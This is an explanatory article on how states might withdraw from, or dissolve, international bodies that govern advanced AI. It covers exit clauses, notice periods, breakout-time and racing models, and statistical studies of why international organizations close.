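# Withdrawal from, and dissolution of, international institutions that govern advanced AI

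## What leaving and closing would mean for an international AI body

International institutions for advanced AI are bodies through which states jointly study, limit, inspect or build the most capable AI systems. Like other organizations of states, they can lose members or close. Scholars have studied both events in arms control, trade and health. The subject is newer for AI and partly hypothetical, since no international body yet has the power to limit anyone's AI. The terms a founding agreement should set for leaving and closing depend a good deal on what a departing state would take with it.

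Suppose that forty states have set up an agency that forbids any single training run above a fixed size and sends inspectors to count the chips in registered data centres. One of the two largest AI powers then gives six months' notice that it will leave. The limit still applies during those six months, and the inspectors leave when they end. The chips, the models the country's companies have already trained and the engineers who trained them all remain in the country. The other members have the notice period to persuade the government to stay, cut off its supply of new chips, or prepare their own large training runs in case it does leave. The departing government can see those preparations, which give it another reason to leave. If two or three more members follow, the agency may have to close, and someone must then decide who gets its inspection records, which show where the world's AI chips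 are.

### Terms for leaving and closing

An international organization here means a body that at least three states have set up, with a secretariat and regular meetings. Withdrawal is a member's own decision to leave such a body or a treaty. A notice period, six months in the example above, usually runs from the announcement to the day the member's duties end.

The other members can also suspend or expel a member. Suspension temporarily removes some of the member's rights, such as its vote, while its duties continue. Expulsion ends its membership against its will. Expulsion is poorly suited to a body that caps AI training, because it frees the expelled member from the cap.

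Dissolution is the formal end of an organization. It can happen because the members decide on it, a fixed term runs out, or too few members remain. A successor takes over some of the functions, property or duties of the organization that closed. Many organizations never close. A zombie organization still exists in law but does little or nothing of what its founders created it to do. For an inspecting agency, this could be worse than closure, since governments might go on relying on inspections that nobody carries out.

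### What a departing state holds

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights. During training, computers repeatedly pass enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. When the trained model is run, computers use the weights to calculate an answer to a request, without changing them. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a service with millions of users, or a large team of AI agents, still needs data centres.

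"Compute" means both the chips and data centres that do this work and the number of operations they perform. A common yardstick for a very large training run is 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips could each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that rate in practice, they would take about 29 days to reach that total.

The trained model is small by comparison. A model of one trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit connection can transfer it in under half an hour.

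Chips and weights pose different problems when a member leaves, because chips are bulky and inspectors can count them, while anyone who copies the weights file has the model. A state can also rent compute in someone else's data centre. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers. A state that rents can lose its compute as soon as the host cuts the connection, but it keeps any data centres it owns. One of the first things to ask about any departing member is therefore where its chips are.

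### Three kinds of body

The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies under seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. A coarser division, based on what members have handed over to the body, is enough for discussing exit.

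States hand over very little to a forum or scientific panel, so a state that leaves gives up only a seat and some influence, and nothing dangerous changes hands. But such a body can lose its authority. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this risk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientific bodies advising governments need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that those that fail to balance the two "lose authority and wither". A body can become a zombie organization this way without any member withdrawing.

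Members of an agency that sets limits and carries out inspections give up some freedom of action and let outsiders check what they do. A state that withdraws is no longer subject to either the limits or the inspections. The end of inspections may matter as much as the end of the limits, because the remaining members no longer know whether the departed state has started a forbidden training run, and they may plan for the worst. Dissolution has the same effect on every member at once.

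In a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, states pool money and staff to build AI together. A departure then also raises the question of who keeps the shared property, as in the break-up of a firm. The state that hosts the data centre has the chips within its borders regardless of the contract, and any member whose engineers had access to the model weights may already have a copy. Members that do not host the data centre worry about losing access to it, and their dependence on compute in another country is a weakness even if no member leaves. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes how strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused outages in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

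Real bodies may well mix these types. The standard example of a dual mandate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher argues that an AI agreement would need something similar because most states will not accept binding limits unless they get access to the technology in return. If so, an inspecting agency would also distribute compute or models, and its founders would have to decide whether a state that leaves may keep what it received in return for joining.

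### What exists in December 2026

The only international AI bodies so far are forums, panels and an organization for cooperation. The UN General Assembly created two bodies together in 2025, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

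The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns for EJIL: Talk!, reviews the participants' statements. It found that access to AI technology was a recurring theme, but found very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The Dialogue's co-chairs wrote in their summary that views still differ on the "institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

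Neither UN body has a membership separate from the UN's, so a state has nothing to withdraw from. It can stay away or stop cooperating. The General Assembly could presumably end either body with another resolution.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closer to an international organization in the strict sense. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, along with China. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The count may since have risen to 38 founding members, the figure given in Mchunu's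 *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a personal post that relays a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing. The post also reports that China has ratified the agreement.

WAICO's published aims are broad. Xinhua lists promoting international cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists widening access to AI technologies and services. The aims mention neither caps on training nor inspections. A member that left would give up its seat and perhaps some technical help, but its departure would not reduce anyone's oversight of data centres.

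The most prominent new proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
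- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Of these provisions, the one for independent experts comes closest to inspection, and none limits training. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, no power to compel anybody. If the compact ends up as a statement of principles, a government could leave it by ignoring it, without a formal letter or a notice period.

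It would also need the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes, and their leaders have taken opposing positions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Business Standard's headline has "robust regulations" instead. The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation also covers domestic law, while "globalist" singles out international control.

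American policy had already been moving against new institutions. In September a White House official announced that the United States would press G20 members not to establish any AI oversight bodies, Stan reported, citing Reuters. That week the G20 agreed on principles for emerging technologies meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

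Bodies that would cap training or own models jointly have therefore only been proposed. Stauffacher proposes a binding agreement on extreme risks. It would cover systems that are trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations and also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems, and the UN panel would review the threshold. Other writers have drafted whole treaties, some with withdrawal clauses. With the United States opposed, none of these proposals looks close to adoption. But if a body were negotiated in a hurry, for instance after a serious accident, its exit terms would probably come from whatever drafts were available, which is a reason to work on those terms early.

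### Why AI may differ from earlier subjects of cooperation

States have left and closed many organizations, and that record is the main evidence about what would happen to an AI body. There are three plausible but unproven reasons to doubt that the record applies to AI.

**Model weights can be copied.** When a state leaves an arrangement over physical goods, the others can ask for the goods back and count what arrives. A state that returns a drive full of weights may have kept copies, and the others cannot tell from the drive. Nor can anyone recall weights that are already public. Stauffacher notes that China releases several of its leading models in a form that any country can use and adapt. However, a copied model does not improve in storage, and using it at scale takes chips, so a state that leaves with the weights but without data centres may have taken much less than it seems. How much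 less is partly a technical question and partly a historical one, because nuclear reactors and fuel have outlasted the agreements under which states supplied them.

**Capability can change within a notice period.** The hypothetical cluster described above could finish six runs of 10^26 operations during a six-month notice period. A cap written in operations also becomes less strict as methods improve, because the same number of operations yields a more capable model. Stauffacher calls fixed compute numbers a weakening proxy for that reason. In a press release quoted by Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said more generally that AI is "outpacing" governments' ability to adapt. A notice period that seemed long when states signed could therefore be too short by the time one of them gave notice.

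The argument is weaker if the cap and the inspections stay in force until the last day, because the departing state then cannot use the notice period for forbidden training and may have to rebuild skills after years under a strict limit. The outcome depends on whether its breakout time (the time it needs to reach the forbidden capability once it stops complying) is longer than the others' response time (the time they need to notice and to stop or match it).

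**A short lead may be worth a great deal.** A state that quits a fishing agreement early gains perhaps a season's catch, but with AI the gain might compound. Burnham's statement warns of systems that improve themselves without human direction, and if that happens, a government six months ahead could use its lead to get further ahead. History gives some reason for doubt, since the United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and this did not settle its rivalry with the Soviet Union. A lead in AI is also hard to keep because a rival that steals a model's weights immediately catches up with that model.

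Nobody can yet tell from the historical record whether a lead in AI lasts, but the record can show how governments behave when they believe a lead would be decisive. Some already talk this way about AI. Trump's stated objection to international governance, as Hürriyet Daily News summarizes it, is that it could hold the United States back in its race with China. A government that thinks this way may leave an international body early, or refuse to join, even if the advantage it fears losing would have disappeared within a year.

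## Theory: when a right to leave prevents or provokes a race

A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive wants an exit clause so that it can leave if a rival cheats, but it also fears that the rival will leave first. Scholars of treaties studied this tension long before anyone proposed a cap on AI training. Much of their argument applies to AI, although they seldom dealt with treaties whose subject can change within months.

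### Why states want a way out

In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2005) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States do not know how a treaty will turn out. If they can leave easily when it goes badly, more of them will ratify it, and they may also accept stricter duties. A government that would never sign a permanent cap of 10^26 operations might sign one it could drop at a few months' notice.

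The drawbacks of a right to leave appear after the treaty is in force. Members may leave, or credibly threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that would rather stay also comply less fully, because they have less reason to spend money on compliance if they fear their partners will quit. Under an AI cap, they could keep surplus chips in a warehouse or a research team on the payroll, which would look to other members like preparation for leaving.

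Negotiators could try to forbid withdrawal altogether. Helfer discusses a study of the ozone treaties in which John Setear argued that an outright bar is presumably best, because states that must deal with each other indefinitely have more to lose by cheating. Helfer objects that Setear considers only a treaty that everyone has already joined, and that a bar on leaving drives states away during the negotiations.

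A ban on withdrawal may still work for a small group of states if all of them must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The five states around the Caspian Sea chose this design for their 2003 convention on its marine environment, and the drafters removed an exit clause from an earlier version. Few states can train the most capable AI models, so the design is conceivable for AI. But any one of them could block the treaty by refusing to ratify. States under enough pressure also leave whether or not the text allows it. Indonesia, for example, left the United Nations in 1965, though it later returned.

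A state with no lawful way out can also stay in and cheat. Withdrawal is public, while a breach is often secret, so the other members of an AI agreement would much rather be told that a state is leaving than discover that it has hidden a data centre. For treaties in general, Helfer sees some value in letting states leave if they would otherwise become habitual violators. This is less reassuring for an AI cap, because the state most likely to cheat is also the one that the other members most want to keep inspecting.

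### Threats to leave, and what a leaver loses

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. A member can leave ("exit") or stay and press for improvement ("voice"). For example, parents who dislike a public school can move their child or complain. Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice, because people who can leave have less reason to push for changes.

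States often leave an institution, or threaten to leave, to gain more influence over it. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after pressing both organizations to change. The notice period suits this tactic because a state can announce that it is leaving, make demands, and stay if the others meet them. The tactic works best for powerful states because their departure would hurt the others most.

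An AI agency would depend heavily on the United States and China, so either could use a notice of withdrawal to press for changes to a rule it disliked. A longer notice period gives the other members more time to prepare for a departure, but also more time to make concessions.

How much a state loses by leaving a treaty depends on whether the other members can shut it out of the benefits. Members of a trade agreement can deny low tariffs to a state that quits, but a state that quits an agreement to protect the ozone layer still benefits from the ozone layer. Helfer concludes that negotiators can safely include generous exit clauses in treaties whose benefits can be denied to states that leave, because the prospect of losing those benefits keeps members in.

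A cap on AI training is closer to the ozone case, and in one respect worse, since the leaver gains a competitive advantage while the others keep to the cap. Access to shared compute is more like a tariff cut. An agency that supplied compute, as under the dual mandate Stauffacher favours, could deter members from leaving because they would lose that access. Model weights fit neither comparison well, because the members can deny a leaver the next model but not the ones it has already copied.

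A state that leaves may also lose goodwill. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms relations with the treaty's other members in particular, who then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. For most treaties that is a serious loss, but it would probably not deter a government that thought it was about to win a decisive race.

### Suspending a duty instead of leaving

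An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty temporarily while remaining a member. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled how such clauses work in trade. In their model, two governments have agreed on low tariffs. In each period, domestic firms press for protection, and nobody can predict how strongly. A government can keep the agreement, break it for good, or pay a penalty and raise tariffs for that period only.

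If the penalty for using the escape clause is low, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is so high that governments would lose less by leaving permanently, the first severe shock ends the agreement. At some level in between, governments use the clause occasionally and then return to compliance. World trade rules offer some evidence that the size of the penalty matters. Governments invoked the general escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used duties against "dumped" imports, which carried a smaller penalty, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on.

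The model depends on a government being able to lower a tariff after raising it. Suppose an AI agreement let a member exceed the training cap for three months and then return. The member would keep the new AI model it had trained, so a temporary suspension would produce a permanent gain, and the other members would want the same. Escape clauses make more sense for duties that a state can resume without having gained much, such as a reporting deadline.

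Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties mostly lack escape clauses, though some permit withdrawal. They suggest the reason is that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control. That may not be true of AI, since large companies have a direct stake in the limits. The better reason to leave escape clauses out of a training cap is that no one could undo the training done under them.

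### The last-round problem

Rosendorff and Milner also give the condition under which two states keep an agreement that has no escape clause. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and then never again. Let B be the one-time gain from cheating, P what a state gets in each period of cooperation, and N what it gets in each period after a breakdown. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. Cooperation lasts if

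B < (P − N) × δ / (1 − δ).

If cheating once is worth three periods' gains from cooperation, δ has to be above 0.75.

The weight δ partly reflects how likely the agreement is to survive into the next period, so a rumour that a member will leave lowers it. In a period that everyone knows is the last, the future has no weight, and each state does best by cheating. If all states foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before either, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. Governments are unlikely to reason that far back, but they can still cheat in an agreement's last year.

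Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the point to a cap that expires on a fixed date. Developers who are confident that the states will not renew it could use the remaining time to buy chips, hire researchers and collect data, without breaking a rule that limits only training. Finke notes that the agreement might have to cover such preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. Because the date is known, everyone with a stake in the outcome also knows when to lobby.

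A notice of withdrawal also creates a last round, on a date the leaver chooses. There may be a last round even without a notice or a fixed end date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country while the world's computing power keeps growing. As compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but governments able to do a similar calculation would start to worry before the date they calculated.

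### What one more competitor does to safety

A departure may also make the resulting AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of this risk, in which several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

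If two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 are both completely safe, they score −0.4 and −0.5, and the more capable team wins. The other team can overtake it by cutting its safety level to 0.85, which raises its score to −0.35 but carries a 15% risk of disaster. The first team can then cut its own safety level, and the two can keep responding to each other this way until neither can do better by changing only its own level.

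How far they go depends on what the model calls enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not mind if another team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds this as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n.

A state that leaves a joint project and starts its own adds a team. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to three raises the risk from zero to 33%. If a quarrel over the departure also raises enmity to 1, the risk is 67%. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the same changes raise the risk from 42% to 53% and then to 75%. These percentages come from made-up inputs and are not forecasts, but they suggest that the bitterness of a departure may matter as much as the departure itself, which favors exit terms that a departing state can follow without a fight.

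An extra team sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 5, e = 0.5), adding a third team lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.6%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. This does not show that ending inspections would reduce risk, because their model contains no agreement and so nothing to inspect. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is that members need not assume the others are cheating. The finding does suggest that inspectors should confirm that everyone is under the cap without revealing how close each member is to the frontier.

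### Breakout time and response time

The teams in that model choose once, all at the same moment, so it cannot help with the length of a notice period. For that, one needs a rough estimate of how fast a leaver could move. Its breakout time b, if training is the only obstacle, is

b = C / (N × f × u),

where C is the number of operations the training takes, N the number of chips, f the operations per second that each chip can perform, and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. The table keeps the earlier example's figures, f = 10^15 and u = 0.4.

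| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 500 years | about 5 years |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | about 29 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | about 7 hours |

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and allow clusters of more than 16 chips (counted in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip) only at monitored sites. A state that withdrew with a single 16-chip cluster would need years to reach the training limit, whereas one with 100,000 chips in an operational data centre could reach it within a working day.

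The leaver's lead over the others, in months, is then

L = r − n − b.

The notice period is n months, and the leaver needs b more months after it ends to gain the forbidden capability. The others need r months from the day of notice to stop the leaver or match it, so the leaver's lead, L, is r − (n + b). If r is 10 and b is 1, four months' notice leaves the leaver five months ahead. With twelve months' notice L is −3, so the others are ready three months before the leaver. If the leaver resumes forbidden training on the day it gives notice, it is nine months ahead however long the notice period is. Notice therefore helps only if the limits stay in force, and inspectors keep checking them, until the notice period ends.

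A right to leave causes racing when L is positive, because the leaver gains from going and every other member knows that someone else could go first. If L is zero or negative, leaving early brings no lead, and the right to leave is fairly harmless. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar test for a race between two blocs: the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning.

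The same work shows how r can depend on the design of the agreement. If both sides can drop their restrictions at will, the second can restart as soon as it detects that the first has done so. If the restrictions are built into the chips, a side that has secretly learned to get around them may gain time while the other is still working out how to disable them on its own chips.

It might seem from the formula that negotiators should simply choose a long notice period. There are three problems with that.

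A long notice period makes cheating more attractive than leaving honestly. A state that trains in secret and escapes detection for two months gets a lead of 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 months, whereas one that gives a year's notice and keeps to the rules ends up three months behind. Inspections therefore have to be good enough to rule out secret training throughout a state's membership, even when nobody is talking of leaving.

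Members also need to be able to leave quickly if an outsider catches up. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest build so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site takes twelve. On this basis, Finke recommends four months' notice, less than most treaties require, so that members can stay ahead. But in the example above, the members need at least nine months' notice to be safe from each other. A notice period of nine to twelve months meets both needs if the outsider takes twelve months to build, but no period does if it takes four. The conflict is easier to resolve if members can monitor or block the outsider's chip purchases, which Finke assumes they cannot do reliably.

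Lastly, the cap binds the members who stay. Suppose their ten-month response takes nine months of preparation and one month of training. With twelve months' notice, they are ready by month nine but may not start training until month twelve, when the leaver also starts. Both finish in month thirteen, so L is 0 instead of −3. For L to be −3, the remaining members must either respond in some other way, such as cutting off the leaver's chips, or have permission to exceed the cap before the leaver does. Such permission would strongly deter withdrawal, but a single notice of withdrawal would then be enough to start the race.

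### Which inputs matter most

The formula for b covers training from scratch. A state that holds the weights of a suitable model has a breakout time near zero for whatever that model can do. This saves a month for a state with 100,000 chips and eight years for a state with 1,000, so copied weights matter most to members without large data centres of their own. But they give no lead over other members that hold the same weights, and a state with few chips can run the model only on a small scale.

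Better methods reduce C. Suppose, as a guess, that the operations needed for a given capability fall sixfold each year. The breakout time with 100,000 chips would then drop from 29 days to 16 during four months' notice, and to about 5 during a year's notice. Either way, L changes by less than a month. Over three years, however, the breakout time with 1,000 chips would drop from eight years to 13 days. At that rate, progress in methods matters little within a notice period but a lot over the life of an agreement, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. If AI systems greatly sped up such research, progress in methods would become a problem within notice periods too.

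The location of the chips matters more. By Finke's figures, a leaver that has been renting compute abroad may need four to twelve months to build a data centre, even if it can get the chips. Its breakout time is then 5 to 13 months instead of 1, and with four months' notice L falls from 5 to between 1 and −7.

Of the other inputs, the treaty fixes n, inspectors can count N, and manufacturers publish f. The share u is an estimate, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 only shortens the breakout from 29 days to 23. C is much less certain because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. The formula also leaves out failed runs, so a real breakout would probably take longer.

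The response time r is a guess, and it can change the sign of L. With four months' notice and b = 1, L is −2 if the other members need three months to respond and 13 if they need eighteen. The closest evidence is the gap between American and Chinese models, which Finke puts at around seven months and Scher and colleagues at around six. But both countries are now developing AI as fast as they can. After several years under a cap, the remaining members might have sold their data centres and lost their best engineers, which would make r longer. They could keep r short by holding chips and staff in reserve, if they could persuade each other that the reserves were not for a breakout of their own.

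## Statistical studies of organizations that closed or stopped working

The calculations above assumed that the agency would keep working until a member left, but many international organizations have failed sooner. Political scientists have counted those that closed over the past two centuries, and have begun to count those that stayed open but stopped doing their job. None of these organizations limited AI and few had inspectors, so the counts serve mainly as base rates, which give a first guess about an AI body before its details are known.

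### How many organizations have closed

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed.

Successors with a substantially different membership or mandate replaced 61 organizations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Another 58 dissolved, usually because their members decided to end them. Forty merged with or were absorbed by another organization. Forty-eight fell into disuse, meaning they showed no sign of activity for more than ten years, even if they still formally existed. Only four closed because their founding treaties expired, so there is almost no statistical evidence about the fixed end dates that Finke discusses.

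The organizations that closed or stopped working had lasted 23 years on average. This average is a poor forecast for a new body because it excludes every organization that survived. Of all 561 organizations, about 8% closed or stopped working within ten years of their founding, and about 20% within twenty.

The share of international organizations that closed or stopped working has varied widely by decade. It was 29% in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) regrouped the cases by periods of upheaval and calm, and found a rate of 27% per decade from 1939 to 1949 and 6% per decade from 1979 to 1988.

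During the Second World War, 55% of organizations less than ten years old died, twice the overall rate. But in the latest upheaval, from 1989 to 1998, only 10% of young organizations died, compared with 18% of all organizations.

### Members, mandate and age

Both articles use the Cox model, a method common in medical research, to separate the influence of one feature from another. It compares organizations that died at a given age with others that reached the same age, and estimates a hazard ratio for each feature. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the yearly risk of death.

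In the 2018 results, each additional member is associated with a yearly risk about 3% lower, so a body with five members would have three to four times the risk of one with 45. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded membership at the end of an organization's life, or in 2015 for the survivors. Successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them, so part of the difference in membership is probably a result of success rather than a cause.

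Technical and scientific bodies had about 0.6 times the risk of ending that economic bodies had. Security bodies' risk was not clearly different from that of economic bodies when counting all endings, but it was about 1.8 times as high when counting only closures without a successor or merger. Technical bodies more often hand their work to another organization, while security bodies tend to close for good, perhaps because the threat or alliance behind them has gone.

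41% of regional organizations died, compared with 28% of global ones. European organizations appear seven times as likely to die as global ones, a much larger gap, in a model that holds other features fixed, including restricted membership. But regional bodies restrict their membership almost by definition, and the same model associates restriction with a lower risk.

Survival chances fall fastest during an organization's first thirty years and level off at around fifty. Older organizations may last because governments have built their own routines around them, or they may be the ones that were useful enough to survive that long.

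The First World War allows a simpler comparison because it affected every organization at once. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 probably did not survive the war. Those 16 had seven members on average, while the survivors had 14. Only two of the 19 technical bodies closed or stopped working, compared with both security bodies, although two security bodies are a very small sample.

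Formal powers did not clearly protect organizations during the Second World War and its aftermath. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni scored organizations from 0 to 3 for central dispute settlement, monitoring and enforcement. Those that closed or stopped working between 1939 and 1949 averaged 0.6, slightly above the survivors' 0.4. With only 19 organizations in the first group, the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that inspection powers help an organization last.

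### Large secretariats

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organization's design helps it survive. They sampled 150 of the 534 organizations in the Correlates of War list, a standard dataset. The sample matched the list's mix of regions and policy fields and deliberately included prominent bodies such as NATO. In 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed, 36 had ended without a successor, new organizations had replaced 16, and existing ones had absorbed nine.

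This study counts an organization as dead if no other body has taken over its work and it has fewer than three members, has no secretariat, or has not held a full meeting for ten years. A secretariat with more than 50 permanent staff counts as large.

Large secretariats had by far the clearest link with survival. From 1945 to 2014, a large organization's yearly risk of closing or stopping work was roughly a ninth of a small one's (coefficient −2.22, hazard ratio e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11). Over the whole period since 1815, the ratio is about 0.23. These estimates are imprecise, since the standard error gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.59 for the post-1945 ratio, and only four large organizations in the sample closed or stopped working.

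A large staff could keep an organization alive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or looking for other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and kept operating. But governments may also give large staffs to organizations they already value, and Debre and Dijkstra do not try to settle which explanation is right.

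They also found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers are for organizations that failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they coded the organization as small. This could make failed organizations look smaller than they were and so exaggerate how much a large staff protects an organization.

Unlike Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, they found that the number of members had no clear effect on whether an organization died. They used each year's membership instead of the final figure, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wars between members made no clear difference either. Organizations that could decide by majority vote were more likely to die in roughly their first ten years, but less likely to die after that.

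Clauses on withdrawal and amendment had no measurable effect on survival, but only about a quarter of the organizations lacked them, so the comparison group was small. Such clauses may still affect whether states join, as Helfer argues, but a dataset limited to organizations that states did create cannot test that.

Replacement followed a different pattern from death. States were more likely to replace an organization if its members voted less alike in the UN General Assembly or if it had weak formal institutions. A split between the United States and China might therefore lead to a new AI body on different terms, if they still wanted one.

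### Large organizations that died anyway

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, studied major organizations that had died. They call an organization major if it has at least half the world's states as members, strong formal powers such as binding adjudication, or at least 50 staff. Of 153 major organizations, 16 had died (10%), compared with 124 of 381 minor ones (33%). After checking the records by hand, they raised the number of major deaths to 21, which would put the rate at about 14%. None of the 11 organizations that met all three conditions had died.

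One argument is that major organizations usually survive because a replacement is hard to negotiate, because members can put the existing offices and expertise to new uses, and because officials adapt or resist. These protections can fail. After the Second World War, governments thought a fresh start was worth the effort of replacing the League of Nations. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 but closed in 1952. Its main assets were camps in Western Europe, which were little use once the refugees had left. The United States, which paid more than half the budget, also wanted it closed.

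An AI agency could have similar weaknesses. Its most valuable asset might be detailed knowledge of particular data centres, which loses value as companies build new ones. If one large AI power paid most of the budget, a big staff would do little to protect the agency from that power.

The 2024 article *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* studied the 534 organizations on the Correlates of War list and found that those whose tasks and subjects overlapped more with others were more likely to survive, even though such organizations might be expected to compete for money. This held only where the organizations shared members, and the effect was strongest where the most powerful states dominated them. The proposed explanation is that governments engage in forum-shopping, taking each issue to whichever organization suits them best, and so have a reason to keep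 several going.

International AI bodies already overlap. If the finding carries over, this overlap could help each body survive, but partly because a powerful state could choose to work through the least demanding one. That option would make it harder for any of them to enforce a training cap.

### Why the death rate depends on the definition

The headline rates differ mainly because scholars disagree on whether to count an organization as dead when another has replaced or absorbed it. The table gives rates under both definitions where the published counts allow it.

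| Study | Organizations | Endings counted as death | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | All | 39% |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | Dissolution, disuse and expiry only | 20% |
| Dijkstra and Debre | 534 | Endings without replacement or absorption | 26% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | All | 41% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | Endings without replacement or absorption | 24% |

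About two in five organizations have ended under the broad definition, and between a fifth and a quarter under the narrow one. The studies' results are therefore closer when compared on the same definition than their headline figures are.

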